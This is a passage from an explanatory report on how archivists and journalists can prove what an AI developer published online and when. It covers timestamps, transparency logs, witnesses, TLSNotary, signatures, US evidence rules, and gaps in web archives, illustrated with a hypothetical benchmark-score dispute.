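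Witnesses perform this comparison routinely. A witness stores the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When the operator sends a new one, the witness requires a consistency proof from the old checkpoint to the new one, and signs only if the proof is valid. An honest witness that has signed the 81% list will refuse to sign the 74% list. Witnesses usually include the time in their signatures, so readers also get a date from someone other than the operator.

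Readers have to decide how many witnesses' signatures are enough. In Sigsum, a small log system for signatures, each reader's software follows a policy. As Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* explains, the policy lists the logs and witnesses the reader accepts and sets a quorum, the number of witnesses that must have signed. transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* recommends a fixed pool of M witnesses, N of which must sign, to guarantee that everyone sees the same list.

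That guarantee depends on how many witnesses there are and how many sign each list. If two conflicting lists each have N signatures from the same M witnesses, at least 2N − M witnesses must have signed both.

| Quorum | Witnesses that must have signed both lists | Dishonest witnesses the rule can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 0 | None, and honest witnesses can still sign different lists |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 0 |
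| 3 of 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |

A quorum therefore has to be more than half the pool. A higher quorum protects better against dishonest witnesses, but it makes the log stall more easily. Under the 4 of 5 rule, two offline witnesses block every new checkpoint.

Witnesses don't check whether an entry is true. In transparency.dev's example of a log for firmware, the software built into devices, a witness couldn't tell whether an entry was for legitimate firmware. Similarly, a witness couldn't tell whether Alder's page really said 81%. Somebody else has to compare the captures with other evidence.

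Much of the witness network was still under construction in the first half of 2026. Google had witnesses for development and staging (final testing before full service) and was preparing one for production. It warned users not to rely on the development witness, which it might reset or withdraw without notice. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* reports that the network operator was running testing and staging witnesses and building a production one. IPng has promised to support the first two until December 2029. Geomys, which maintains open-source cryptographic software, also runs a staging witness. Its *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns of "decent odds of encountering bugs".

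Rekor's software has supported witnessing since a November update listed in Sigstore's *Releases*. An archive could start using the available witnesses now, but it would be unwise to reject every checkpoint that lacks their signatures until more witnesses offer a dependable service. Until then, an archive can timestamp its checkpoints and send them to other archives so that readers can compare copies.

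The methods differ in the trust they require, their precision and their cost:

| Method | Whom the reader must trust | Precision of the date | Cost to the archivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash in the archive's own database | The archive | Only the archive's word | Almost nothing |
| RFC 3161 timestamp | The timestamp authority | About a second | Often free |
| OpenTimestamps | Bitcoin's miners as a group | A few hours, or a day to be safe | Free |
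| Log without witnesses | The operator, for the date and for showing everyone the same list | Depends on the operator's clock | Free on a public log; servers and upkeep for a private one |
| Log with witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | Depends on the witnesses' clocks | As above, plus the work of arranging witnesses |

### Dating a record from both sides

A timestamp shows only that a file existed by a certain date, so someone can use a new timestamp to make an old file look current. Suppose Alder corrects its page from 81% to 74% on 20 April and publishes a notice. A customer who saved the old page in March has it timestamped on 10 May and claims that Alder was still advertising 81% that day. The timestamp is genuine, since the file did exist on 10 May, but it doesn't show what was on Alder's website that day.

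To prove that a record was made no earlier than a certain moment, its maker has to include something nobody could have known before then. The US standards institute NIST, for instance, publishes a new random number every minute. The hash of the latest Bitcoin block also works, though its time is uncertain by the same few hours. If a record contains the random number from 2:02 p.m. on 10 May and has a timestamp from 2:05 p.m., somebody put it together within those three minutes.

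This method dates the record, but not necessarily the page inside it. A record made in March would fail the test because it lacks the May number, but the customer could put the March page in a new record, add the May number and have the result timestamped. An honest archive can still use both limits to show that it completed each record within minutes and so had little time to alter it. The archive could date the page itself only if Alder's server included the random number in its reply and the archive had proof that the reply came from that server.

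### Timestamping many versions and revealing one

A person can also abuse timestamps by obtaining them for conflicting versions of a record. In March, a dishonest archive employee could create one capture showing a score of 81% and another showing 74%, and have both timestamped the same afternoon. In May, the employee could produce whichever is more useful and delete the other. The surviving capture would have a genuine timestamp from March.

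A timestamp can make a guess look like knowledge. On a benchmark with 41 questions and no partial credit, there are only 42 possible scores. Someone could timestamp a separate prediction for each score before the result comes out, then publish only the correct one.

Timestamp authorities don't usually publish lists of the tokens they issue, so a reader has no way to find the other 41 tokens. The tokens' serial numbers don't help, because the numbers in between may belong to other customers. OpenTimestamps makes the search even harder, since its software normally mixes a random value into each hash for privacy.

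A numbered public log solves this problem if the archive commits in advance to one log and one signing key. The reader can then see that the archive registered two captures of Alder's launch page that afternoon, as entries 31 and 32, and ask for both. If the archive shows only entry 31, the reader knows that it is withholding entry 32, although the hash doesn't reveal what that capture contains. In SCITT, each statement also has a subject identifier, so readers can find all the statements about one page without searching the whole log.

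The archive could still hide a version in another log, register it under another name or never register it. Birkholz and colleagues point out that issuers can submit some statements and withhold others, and advise readers to reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. Readers should accept only web captures recorded in the log that the archive named beforehand. They would then reject a second version that turned up later with a timestamp but no entry in that log.

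### How archivists renew old proofs

A dispute over a safety claim may begin decades after the developer published it. By then the log may have closed, the timestamp authority may have stopped using its key, or researchers may have found a weakness in the hash function.

Logs can close quickly. In *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, Valsorda (2026) announced a plan to make a certificate log read-only, copy it to the Internet Archive and a specialised archive, and take the original offline, all within about a week. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, also decided to shut down its 2025 logs. In *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*, McPherrin (2026) explained that two of them would stay online in read-only form until at least the end of February 2026. These closures were routine, since operators replace certificate logs every year or less, but an archive whose proofs existed only on the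 log's website would still lose them.

The archivist should therefore keep the inclusion proof, the signed checkpoint and the operator's public key with each capture, so that readers can check the entry without contacting the log. Birkholz and colleagues tell SCITT services to keep old public keys available for as long as anyone may need them, but also require anyone who holds a receipt to keep a copy of the key.

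If a key is about to expire, the archivist can ask a different authority to timestamp the old token. Suppose an authority signed the hash of Alder's page in 2026, and its key expires in 2036. In 2035, the archivist hashes the 2026 token and has a second authority sign the result. The second token proves that the first existed while its key was still secure, so the first can't have been forged with the old key after 2036. Renewal requires only the tokens, so renewing millions of them takes little work, and one Merkle tree can cover them all.

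If SHA-256 starts to look unsafe in 2040, the archivist has to reread every original file, hash it together with its old tokens using a stronger function, and get a new timestamp. Timestamping only the old tokens again is not enough, because they contain only SHA-256 hashes, and a forger might eventually be able to construct a false page that matches one. A reader in 2050 would first verify the 2040 token with the stronger function, which would show that the file and its 2026 token both existed before anyone could forge a match. The IETF standardised both kinds of renewal, timestamping old tokens again and rehashing the original files, in 2007 as part of its Evidence Record Syntax, RFC 4998.

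A new timestamp is useful only if it is added before a forger can match the old hash. If it is added after that, in 2040 for example, it proves only that some file with that hash existed in 2040, and that file might be the forgery.

SCITT has a simpler method for keys. The holder of a receipt can ask the service for a new one, signed with the current key, for the same entry at the same position in the log. This works only if the service is still running, and it doesn't change the hash function. Steele and colleagues define the receipt format for trees that use SHA-256, and another function would need its own entry in the official registry. If someone steals a service's key, Birkholz and colleagues allow the service to roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. An archive would have to resubmit any captures it had registered after that point. Those captures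 would lose their original positions in the log but keep any timestamps obtained elsewhere.

Signatures are likely to need renewal before hashes do. A large quantum computer could derive the private keys behind the signatures that most logs and timestamp authorities use today, and its owner could then sign tokens with false dates. SHA-256 is much less vulnerable, since the best known quantum attack would still take about 2^128 steps to match a given hash. An OpenTimestamps proof depends on hashes and Bitcoin's accumulated computation, not on a signature from the calendar server, so it is a good backup for an RFC 3161 token.

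Engineers have begun to prepare for the change. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) reports that most of Sigstore deliberately used a single signature method, together with SHA-256. The company helped make the method replaceable and wrote implementations of LMS and ML-DSA, two signature methods that should resist quantum computers. IPng already publishes ML-DSA keys for its testing and staging witnesses. Archivists can start preparing before every service has switched, by recording which hash function, signature method and key each proof depends on. Without these records, they will have trouble finding the proofs that need renewal.

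## Proving that the developer published the text

Hashes, timestamps and logs can show whether a file changed after the archive recorded it (its integrity), but not where the file came from (its origin). They can't expose a page that someone forged before recording it.

The claim that Alder Labs' server sent a page is weaker than the claim that Alder's staff meant to publish it. If an intruder plants a false score on Alder's website, only the weaker claim is true.

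### Why an encrypted connection doesn't help

Browsers and websites encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, which also assures visitors that they have reached the right site. A recording of a TLS connection does not by itself prove what the site sent. TLSNotary (2025) describes two phases of the connection. In the handshake, the browser and the server agree on an encryption method and generate secret keys for that session. In the record phase, they use those keys to encrypt the data they exchange.

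The server proves its identity only during the handshake, when it signs some of the opening messages. It doesn't sign the page it sends afterwards, but gives each piece a short tag calculated from the contents and a session key that the browser also has. Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) point out in *DECO* that anyone who controls the browser can therefore forge any session data.

A toy tag shows the problem:

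tag = (a × message + b) mod 101

Suppose the session key is a = 7 and b = 5. Alder's server sends the score 81 with the tag 67. A customer who has the same key can calculate the tag for 74, which is 18, and write down "74, tag 18" as if the server had sent it. The customer knows which record is real, but a journalist who receives both can't tell, since both tags are correct. A WARC file doesn't help, because it contains the decrypted responses without the tags.

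### The archive's own word

In most disputes over old web pages, people rely on the archive's statement that its software received the page from a certain address. This is usually good evidence, because a large archive rarely has a stake in what a page says. But readers have to trust the archive's staff and security, so they should at least know who runs it. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) lists eight popular archives, whose operators include the Internet Archive, a Harvard library laboratory and a Portuguese public foundation. The operators of two others on the list, Ghost Archive and archive.today, are unknown.

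In February 2026, editors of the English Wikipedia found that archive.today had altered some of its captures. The archive's operator was in a dispute with Jani Patokallio, who had examined who might be behind the service on his blog Gyrovague in 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack*, Patokallio's name had replaced that of a person called "Nora" in captures of somebody else's blog post, which made it look as if he had written comments there. Patokallio is a party to the dispute, but he agrees on the main point in Gyrovague's *archive.yesterday* and adds that his name appeared in a series of archived articles that had nothing to do with him.

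The operator soon changed the captures back. Without outside copies, the editors would then have had only their memories and screenshots. In the comments below Mitchsavl's *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, an editor writes that they had posted archived links to the altered pages during the discussion. The operator couldn't edit these copies, so other people could still see the false name after archive.today had removed it.

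The evidence of alteration emerged on 18 February, and on 20 February the editors decided to stop using the service and remove its links. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports more than 695,000 links on about 400,000 pages. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that 15% had no replacement, which would be roughly 104,000 links.

The operator had also used the archive for a denial-of-service attack, an attempt to overload a website with requests. From about 11 January, archive.today's CAPTCHA page made visitors' browsers contact Patokallio's blog every 300 milliseconds. heise online's *Archive.today* reported this before the alterations came to light. The attack prompted Wikipedia's discussion, and Patokallio writes that opinion was already leaning towards removal when editors discovered the false name. The altered captures are direct evidence about the archive's reliability,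 but the attack isn't, because an operator can misuse visitors' computers and still keep accurate files.

One commenter objected that the discussion had closed just over seven hours after the report of tampering, and that a single unusual case didn't discredit the whole archive. Nobody has shown how many captures the operator altered, and the number may be tiny, but a reader without an outside hash can't tell which ones they are. A capture from archive.today can still lead a researcher to better evidence, but it shouldn't settle a dispute alone.

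### Several unconnected captures

Captures from several archives reduce the need to trust any one of them. Suppose each archive has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having falsified a particular capture. If two unconnected archives each fetched Alder's page and both show 81%, the chance that both falsified it independently is 1 in a million. If the second archive only copied the first one's capture, the chance of a false record is still about 1 in 1,000, because the copy repeats any error in the original.

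Unconnected archives can also share a source of error. If an intruder had altered Alder's page that day, both archives would have recorded the same false score. If the chance of such an intrusion were 1 in 10,000, adding a third or fourth archive wouldn't reduce it. Alder could also cause the same error in both archives. Kirchner and colleagues found that publishers could influence the captures made by every archive in their study. Matching captures are therefore stronger evidence that the archives were honest than that the website was honest and uncompromised.

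The dispute over Joy-Ann Reid's blog shows why it matters who fetched a page. Reid, a host on the US television network MSNBC, apologised in December 2017 for old posts about gay people that a Twitter user had found. That month her lawyers told the Internet Archive that somebody had inserted fraudulent posts, either in its captures or on the original blog. The Archive replied that it had found no sign of tampering, and it declined to remove the captures. It noted that different organisations had archived at least some of the disputed posts on different dates.

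In *Why we need multiple web archives* (Web Science and Digital Libraries Research Group, 2018), Michael Nelson matched several of the posts to captures in the Library of Congress. He cautioned that the captures weren't independent observations, because the Internet Archive had probably made them on the library's behalf. The matching captures still made later tampering very unlikely, since an intruder would have had to alter the same posts in both archives, but they couldn't rule out a false post on the blog itself.

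Nelson tested that possibility using the times on one capture. The archive's software visited the blog at 5:17 p.m. Florida time on 11 January 2006, if its clock was right. One disputed post was dated 9:23 that morning, about eight hours earlier, and Reid's last post of the day was dated 4:51 p.m. The blogging software let users backdate posts, so an intruder could have added the disputed one at any time before the visit. But the intruder would have had to act in 2006, without knowing when the archive would visit, and hope that Reid, who published six posts that day and twelve the day before, didn't notice. Nelson couldn't exclude an intrusion but thought it would have taken extraordinary circumstances.

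Some people found it suspicious that the archived posts had no comments. Nelson traced this to the problem of replayed pages mixing files from different dates. In the example he examined, the archive had captured the page on 11 January and the file with the comment counts on 7 February. The page's script couldn't find the page's posts in the later file, so it displayed them as if nobody had commented.

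The allegation wasn't absurd, because Lerner, Kohno and Roesner had found weaknesses in the Wayback Machine, although Rhizome's *Web Archives' Photoshop Moment* notes that the Internet Archive had acted quickly to address them. Reid's security consultant later clarified that he wasn't claiming anyone had hacked the archive. Nelson's *The Internet Archive Can't Preserve the Web's History by Itself* reports that Reid then acknowledged that security experts couldn't prove anyone had hacked or manipulated her blog, though she still didn't believe she had written the posts.

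Aturban and colleagues argue that the Internet Archive's denial would have been stronger if an independent service had held hashes of the captures. Those hashes would have helped only for the period after the service first hashed each page. Hashes made in 2006 would have matched whether a post was genuine or planted.

### TLSNotary and related protocols

TLSNotary is meant to fix the weakness in TLS by splitting the session key between the customer and a third party, called a notary, so that the customer never holds all of it. In the toy example, the customer might hold a = 3 and b = 2, while the notary holds a = 4 and b = 3. For the score 81, the customer's part of the tag is 43 and the notary's is 24, which add up to the correct tag, 67. To forge a score of 74, the customer would need the notary's part for that score, 97, which the customer can't calculate.

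The toy notary has to see the score. The real protocol uses multi-party computation, in which two parties calculate a result together without revealing their inputs to each other. It works roughly as follows:

1. The customer's computer connects to Alder's server, and the notary helps to generate the session keys. The server needs no special software.
2. The customer and the notary jointly carry out the encrypted exchange with the server.
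3. The customer commits to the data, which fixes the contents without revealing them to the notary.
4. The notary signs the commitment together with the server's identity.
5. The customer later shows the page, or part of it, to a journalist, who compares it with the signed commitment.

*A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) stresses that the customer can show the signed result to any number of people. But each of them has to trust the notary. TLSNotary (2026) wrote in June that every protocol of this kind directly convinces only the party that took part in the session. A notary that colludes with the customer could sign a page Alder never sent. A cautious reader can ask for signatures from several notaries, but each notary has to be online during the session.

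Showing only part of a page creates another risk, which Zhang and colleagues call a loss of context integrity. A customer could reveal a genuine "81%" from Alder's table but hide the heading that shows it belongs to Heron 2 Pro. DECO, a 2019 protocol with a similar design, lets the customer prove where the text appears in the page. For a public launch post, revealing the whole file is simpler.

TLSNotary isn't yet a dependable archiving tool. IPTF, an Ethereum group working on institutional privacy, reported in April 2026 that current tools supported only TLS 1.2 or a limited part of the newer TLS 1.3. In May, PSE, which develops TLSNotary, listed full support for TLS 1.3 as paused and aimed to release version 1.0 in the second half of the year. Speed is also a limitation, since DECO took 2.85 seconds for a handshake and 2.52 seconds for a query in its 2019 tests. That is acceptable for one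 data file with a benchmark score but slow for a page that needs dozens of files.

A notary could fetch a public page and sign the result, much as a second archive would. TLSNotary is more useful for pages that require a login, or when a developer might treat archives differently from customers. In its standard mode, the request comes from the customer's own connection. The simpler proxy mode passes the traffic through the notary, so the request comes from the notary's address and the server could respond differently.

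### Signatures from the developer

If Alder signed its launch page, readers wouldn't need to trust an archive or a notary to know that the page came from Alder. Alder would have to keep the signing key off its web server, so that someone who broke into the server couldn't use the key.

One way to sign a web page is with a signed exchange, a file that contains the page's address, the server's response and a signature covering both. Google developed the format so that it could deliver other sites' pages from its own servers while the browser still displayed the original address. The signature is valid for at most seven days, to stop browsers from showing outdated pages. An archivist can still verify the signature years later with a copy of the certificate and a trusted timestamp from that period.

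Signed exchanges never became an internet standard. Chrome and related browsers adopted them, but Mozilla and Apple objected. HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF standardised in 2024 as RFC 9421, are a more general method that can cover a hash of a page's contents. With either method, the developer has to provide a signature and the archivist has to save it. A delivery company that serves a developer's pages may also hold the signing key. If it does, the signature doesn't prove that the developer's own staff approved the text.

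A developer can sign documents more easily than web pages. A digital signature in a PDF system card covers the file, so the card can be copied between archives without losing its proof of origin. Developers can also sign changes in Git, the usual system for tracking versions of software. A signed change includes a hash of the files and a reference to the previous change. But archivists should check whose key signed it. When someone edits a file through GitHub's website, GitHub signs the change with its own key, which proves that the edit went through an authorised account but not who was using it.

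Many company emails already carry a signature from the sender's mail server, under a system called DKIM. A reporter who receives an embargoed announcement should therefore keep the original email and not just its text. The signature can cover an attached draft, but not a linked page. The reporter should also save the company's public key, because companies replace their keys and remove the old ones.

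Signing lets the developer control which claims people can prove it published. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to any scheme that needs the server's cooperation, since the server can decide which data to sign. Alder might sign a carefully reviewed system card but leave the table in its launch post unsigned. It might also disown a signature by claiming that someone stole its key, though this is less convincing if a trusted timestamp shows that the signature existed long before the alleged theft.

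An archive's signature on a WACZ file, by contrast, identifies only who made the capture. Webrecorder's draft lets a person sign with a key generated by their browser, or an organisation sign with a certificate for its web domain and add a timestamp. If a journalist receives such a file by email, the organisation's signature shows that it came from that archive and that nobody changed it on the way, and the archive can't easily disown the capture later.

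### How US courts treat archived pages

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that offers a document has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the document is what the party claims. Courts don't require mathematical proof of origin. For a web capture, the party can offer testimony from a witness who knows how the archive works, or evidence that the archive's software produces accurate results. The jury can still decide that the capture is false.

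Since December 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify some electronic evidence in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(13) covers records produced by an electronic process, such as a web archive's software. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. The committee that drafted the rule describes matching hashes as the usual way to show that a copy is exact. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

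The Internet Archive, which lists lawyers and courts among its users, has a standard affidavit for use in court. In it, an employee describes how the Wayback Machine works and confirms that the attached printouts are true copies of the archive's records. According to the affidavit, the date in a capture's address applies to the HTML file and not to the images linked from it. The archive also tells lawyers that they still have to convince the court of what was online at a given time.

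Some judges have accepted captures without a witness by taking judicial notice, while others have refused to do so. Taking judicial notice means treating a fact as established because its source can't reasonably be questioned.

| Case | Support for the capture | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Telewizja Polska v. Echostar*, Illinois federal court, 2004 | Affidavit from an Internet Archive employee | Admitted |
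| *Novak v. Tucows*, New York federal court, 2007 | The plaintiff's own statement | Excluded |
| *United States v. Bansal*, Third Circuit, 2011 | A witness who explained how the Wayback Machine works | Admission upheld |
| *Erickson v. Nebraska Machinery*, California federal court, 2015 | No witness | Judicial notice taken |
| *United States v. Gasperini*, Second Circuit, 2018 | Testimony from the Internet Archive's office manager | Admission upheld |
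| *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring*, Fifth Circuit, 2022 | No witness | Judicial notice held to be an error |

In *Weinhoffer*, a case about the terms of an online auction, the Fifth Circuit held that a private archive's accuracy could reasonably be questioned. Captures can still be admissible, but relying on judicial notice is risky, so a lawyer should get an affidavit or certificate. That would be difficult for a capture from archive.today, whose operator is anonymous.

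Even when a statement is authenticated, courts often exclude it if it is hearsay, meaning it was made outside court and is offered as proof that it is true. However, the rules exempt a party's own statements when an opponent uses them against it, so Alder usually couldn't exclude its own launch page on that ground. US courts generally accept a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity, but legal research cited by Aturban and colleagues found it unsettled whether an archived page counts as a duplicate of the original.

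### When only one capture shows the score

Suppose only one archive has a March capture of Heron 2's page. The capture is dated 14 March and shows the 81% score, and an outside authority timestamped its hash that day. In May, Alder denies that it ever published the score.

The archivist should first check the stored files, because a replay error could have put a score from another date into the March page. If the file with the 81% also dates from 14 March, the timestamp rules out the possibility that an employee invented the score in response to the dispute. An employee could still have invented it in March, but had little reason to before anyone was arguing about the score. The remaining possibility is that someone broke into Alder's website.

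The table ranks the evidence that could settle the matter, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What Alder could still argue |
|---|---|
| An admission by Alder, such as a correction notice that gives the old score | Almost nothing, if Alder accepts that the notice is genuine |
| Alder's signature on the page or document, timestamped before the dispute | Someone stole or misused the key |
| The edit history of Alder's website, obtained through a court order | The history is incomplete, or someone misused an employee's account |
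| A second capture that an unconnected archive fetched itself in March | An intruder had changed the page |
| A TLSNotary record signed by an independent notary | An intruder had changed the page, or the notary and the customer colluded |
| A March news article that quotes the 81% | The reporter made a mistake or used an unpublished draft |
| The single capture, with its timestamp and the archive's affidavit | The archive invented the page, or an intruder had changed it |
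| A customer's screenshot | The customer edited it |

The order can vary. A notarised session could be stronger evidence than a second archive's capture if Alder shows archives different text from what it shows customers. A news article could be stronger than either if the reporter kept a signed email from Alder with the same score. Another archive's copy of the disputed capture would add little, because it would show only that the first archive displayed 81% when somebody made the copy.

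One of the early figures in Engadget's report on GPT-6 Astra also appeared in OpenAI's embargoed draft, so the reporter may have taken it from the draft rather than from OpenAI's website. The article would be fair evidence that the numbers came from OpenAI, but weaker evidence that they appeared on the website.

If the single capture is the only evidence, Alder's server probably did send the 81%. Alder may reply that it was hacked, but only Alder has the server logs and account records that could support this, so a journalist should ask for them and ask when Alder discovered the intrusion. If Alder first mentions a break-in after someone finds the capture, and can't show any trace of one, its denial deserves little weight.

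## Gaps in web archives and what a missing record means

The dispute over Heron 2 would be much harder to settle if no archive had saved Alder Labs' page in March, or if the only capture lacked the file with the score. The missing record could mean either that Alder never published the 81% or that the archive failed to collect it. Which explanation was more likely would depend on how well the archive covered Alder's site.

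### Coverage by page, version and part

Coverage by page is the share of a developer's published addresses that an archive has captured at least once. Coverage by version is the share of the successive texts at one address that the archive holds. Coverage by part is the share of a page's files, such as images and data, that a capture contains.

Suppose Alder has published 20 pages and an archive has captured 18 of them, or 90%. The archive has three of the launch page's four versions, or 75%. Its March capture of that page contains 75 of 76 files, or 99%. If the missing file is the one with the benchmark scores, the capture is no help in a dispute about the 81% score.

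An archivist can usually count a site's pages from its menus and a page's files from the browser's requests. But nobody outside Alder can reliably count a page's versions, because a version that no one saved or mentioned leaves no trace. Estimates of version coverage therefore tend to be too high.

### Why captures are missing

Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) and the parts of the site they should not visit. The convention dates from 1994 and compliance is voluntary, but an archive that complies will have gaps. Luu, in *The googlebot monopoly*, couldn't get a deleted Bell Labs page from the Wayback Machine because Bell Labs had shut out the archive without naming it, by barring every crawler except Google's, Microsoft's and its own.

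A site can also refuse a crawler's requests or make every visitor pass a test first. The archive may then save the test page, and its calendar will show a capture that contains none of the intended page's text. Press Gazette's *Cloudflare says bot blocking is fuelling publisher AI deals* reports that Cloudflare, whose services 20% of websites use, began blocking AI companies' crawlers by default in 2025. The article doesn't report any effect on archives, but a site owner who tightens such settings could easily block an archive's crawler too.

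Scripts cause gaps within a page when they request data only after a click, as in the example of Alder's chart. Login portals cause larger gaps because a crawler normally has no account and can't accept terms of use.

A page's owner can ask an archive to remove its copies. In 2025 researchers found 110,000 shared ChatGPT conversations in the Wayback Machine. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, told Digital Digging (*ChatGPT Confessions gone?*, 2025) that OpenAI had made no large-scale request to exclude them, but that the archive would "probably honor" one. The archive did refuse a request from Joy-Ann Reid's lawyers in 2017. When the Wayback Machine excludes an address, it displays a notice that researchers shouldn't confuse with the message for a page that nobody captured.

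A page's archived history is split when its address changes. If Alder moves its system cards to a new part of its site, a search under the new address finds nothing from before the move, even if the archive has many captures under the old one. Other pages disappear altogether. A 2024 Pew Research Center study, cited by the Internet Archive, found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. About a quarter of the pages that Pew sampled from across the decade had disappeared, and the Wayback Machine had preserved roughly 15% of those. A famous launch post is probably much more likely to be preserved, but an appendix that few people visit may not be.

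Archives can also capture pages too rarely, and the interval between captures can grow without announcement. Gizmodo's *The Wayback Machine’s Snapshotting Operations Are Undergoing a ‘Breakdown’* (2025) cites figures from Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, for the homepages of 100 news sites. The Wayback Machine showed 1.2 million captures from 1 January to 15 May 2025, but only 148,628 from 17 May to 1 October. The average interval between captures of a homepage rose from 16 minutes to 2.2 hours.

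Captures of some sites fell far more than average. According to the extract in Briefly's *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet after a "breakdown"*, the Kyiv Post's homepage went from 85 captures a day to one. The A.V. Club's *The Internet Archive has been archiving way less lately* adds that government websites also had gaps. Graham blamed a breakdown in some archiving projects. He also said that the archive had saved some of the material that appeared to be missing, but had not yet built the indexes that let people find it.

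The Internet Archive's worst recent outage began in October 2024, when attackers took its servers down. Engadget's *The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is fully back in action* (2024) reports that the Wayback Machine returned in read-only mode on 14 October. Save Page Now, which lets anyone request a capture, returned on 4 November, and the archive then began adding pages it had collected since 9 October. Gizmodo's *The Internet Archive Returns Just in the Nick of Time* notes that the archive gave no date for finishing this work. Some collecting had resumed earlier, according to The Record, which quotes the archive's founder, Brewster Kahle, as saying that crawls for national libraries were running again.

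Anthropic published version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 15 October, when the Internet Archive's public saving feature, Save Page Now, was down. It later replaced the file without changing the version number. The copy of the replacement in Zhu's collection of safety frameworks is labelled 1 November and comes from the Internet Archive. If that label is the capture date, the archive was collecting the policy while Save Page Now was still down.

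The Internet Archive's *An Update on Wayback Machine Access* (2026) explains that the Archive's defences against heavy automated traffic sometimes block human readers with error 429, "too many requests". A researcher who gets this error still doesn't know whether a capture exists.

### News sites and forums that restrict the Internet Archive

In January 2026, Nieman Lab searched the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites, using a database compiled by the journalist Ben Welsh. It found that 241 sites disallowed at least one of four crawlers that a monitoring service had linked to the Internet Archive. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* put the total at 382 in May. Of those 382 sites, 342 were local outlets and 93% were in the United States.

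The two counts can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because Nieman Lab found some of the 141 additional sites outside Welsh's database and had added the crawler Heritrix to its list after confirming that the Internet Archive used it. The sites also didn't all decide independently. USA Today Co. owned about 80% of the January group, or roughly 190 of the 241 sites.

A count of robots.txt rules can also be too high or too low. Graham told Nieman Lab that the Wayback Machine doesn't use three of the crawler names that circulate online. Nieman Lab kept one of them in its count because publishers believe the archive uses it, so a site that lists only that name may not be blocking anything. Sandlin (2026), in *Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition*, repeats a Forbes figure of 23 major sites that block "ia_archiverbot", another of the three. Fortune (2026) describes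 all 241 sites as denying the archive access, but counting robots.txt rules can't establish that.

A server can block the Internet Archive without any rule in robots.txt. The Baltimore Banner did this at first and only later added one of the archive's crawlers to the file. Until then, a check of robots.txt would have missed the block. The Banner still admits the crawlers that ChatGPT and Claude use, so AI developers' software can read its reporting while the best-known public archive cannot save it.

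Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive without paying, though none confirmed to Nieman Lab that this had happened. When Reddit announced its own block of the Internet Archive on 11 August 2025, it said it had caught AI companies doing this, according to SiliconANGLE's *Reddit says its blocking the Internet Archive to stop sneaky AI scrapers* (2025). Willison's *Reddit will block the Internet Archive* (2025) quotes The Verge's explanation that the Wayback Machine would lose access to posts, comments and profiles and could record only Reddit's homepage.

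These restrictions all apply to the press and forums that report on AI developers, not to the developers' own sites. They still matter in a dispute because a dated article can confirm what a developer's page once contained. For example, Anthropic announced its decision on Claude Fable 5's hidden restrictions to Wired, but Wired's robots.txt file disallows four of the crawlers on Nieman Lab's list, so the Wayback Machine may not have the article.

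A New York bill, the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, could add to the gaps in web archives. It would require anyone who runs an automated tool on a news site to disclose who they are and what they will do with the content. In August 2026 the Internet Archive (2026) asked the governor to veto the bill, arguing that sites could use this information to block archivists and journalists. The Archive accepts that aggressive AI crawlers do damage, including to its own servers. Large archives usually identify their crawlers already, so the bill would probably affect small archivists more.

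### The developers' own websites

No comparable count seems to exist for AI developers' sites, and no published report shows a large developer blocking the Internet Archive from its safety documents. The available evidence suggests archives can usually capture these companies' pages. The Wayback Machine captured OpenAI's Astra post six times in one afternoon, and Zhu found framework files there from eight of the twelve developers.

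Captures of the developers' products are indirect evidence. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reports that a researcher found shared conversations from several companies' chatbots in the archive. The robots.txt file for OpenAI's tutorial site Spinning Up allows crawlers to access everything, but a hosting service generated it automatically, so it may not reflect a decision by OpenAI.

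This evidence can't show how complete the captures are. A developer can let crawlers access its launch posts but keep a risk report behind a login, or change its crawler rules the day after somebody checks them. An archivist should save each site's robots.txt file along with its pages, so later readers can see which rules applied at the time.

### What Zhu could and could not retrieve

Zhu documented the source of every file, so the framework collection is a useful test of how much an outsider can recover. For each developer, Zhu listed versions from the company's framework page and version history, then from announcements, and then from the Internet Archive's list of captures. Zhu used other people's trackers only to find candidates, and never assumed that a version existed just because its number was missing. For example, Meta's earliest file in the collection is version 1.1, but Zhu doesn't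 list a lost version 1.0.

According to the paper, 35 files came from developers, 14 from the Internet Archive and one from a gated portal, and three known versions could not be retrieved. These add up to 53, but the manifest has only 52 rows. The manifest lists the developer as the source of the portal file, so that file is probably also counted among the 35.

Zhu's collection has 49 of the 52 known documents (94%), including all 43 framework files but only six of the nine companion documents. These shares are upper limits because the list of known documents may be incomplete.

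The fourteen archived files made it possible to document all nine cases in which a developer replaced a file under the same name, including the one in which Meta narrowed its framework. In each case, at least one of the two texts came from the Internet Archive, so the developers' current websites alone would not have been enough.

All three missing documents are the withdrawn versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Only the changelog's dates and short descriptions remain.

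| Version | Date | Time until the next version | What the changelog reports about the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | 73 days | Initial version |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | 98 days | Revised risk tiers in all four risk categories |
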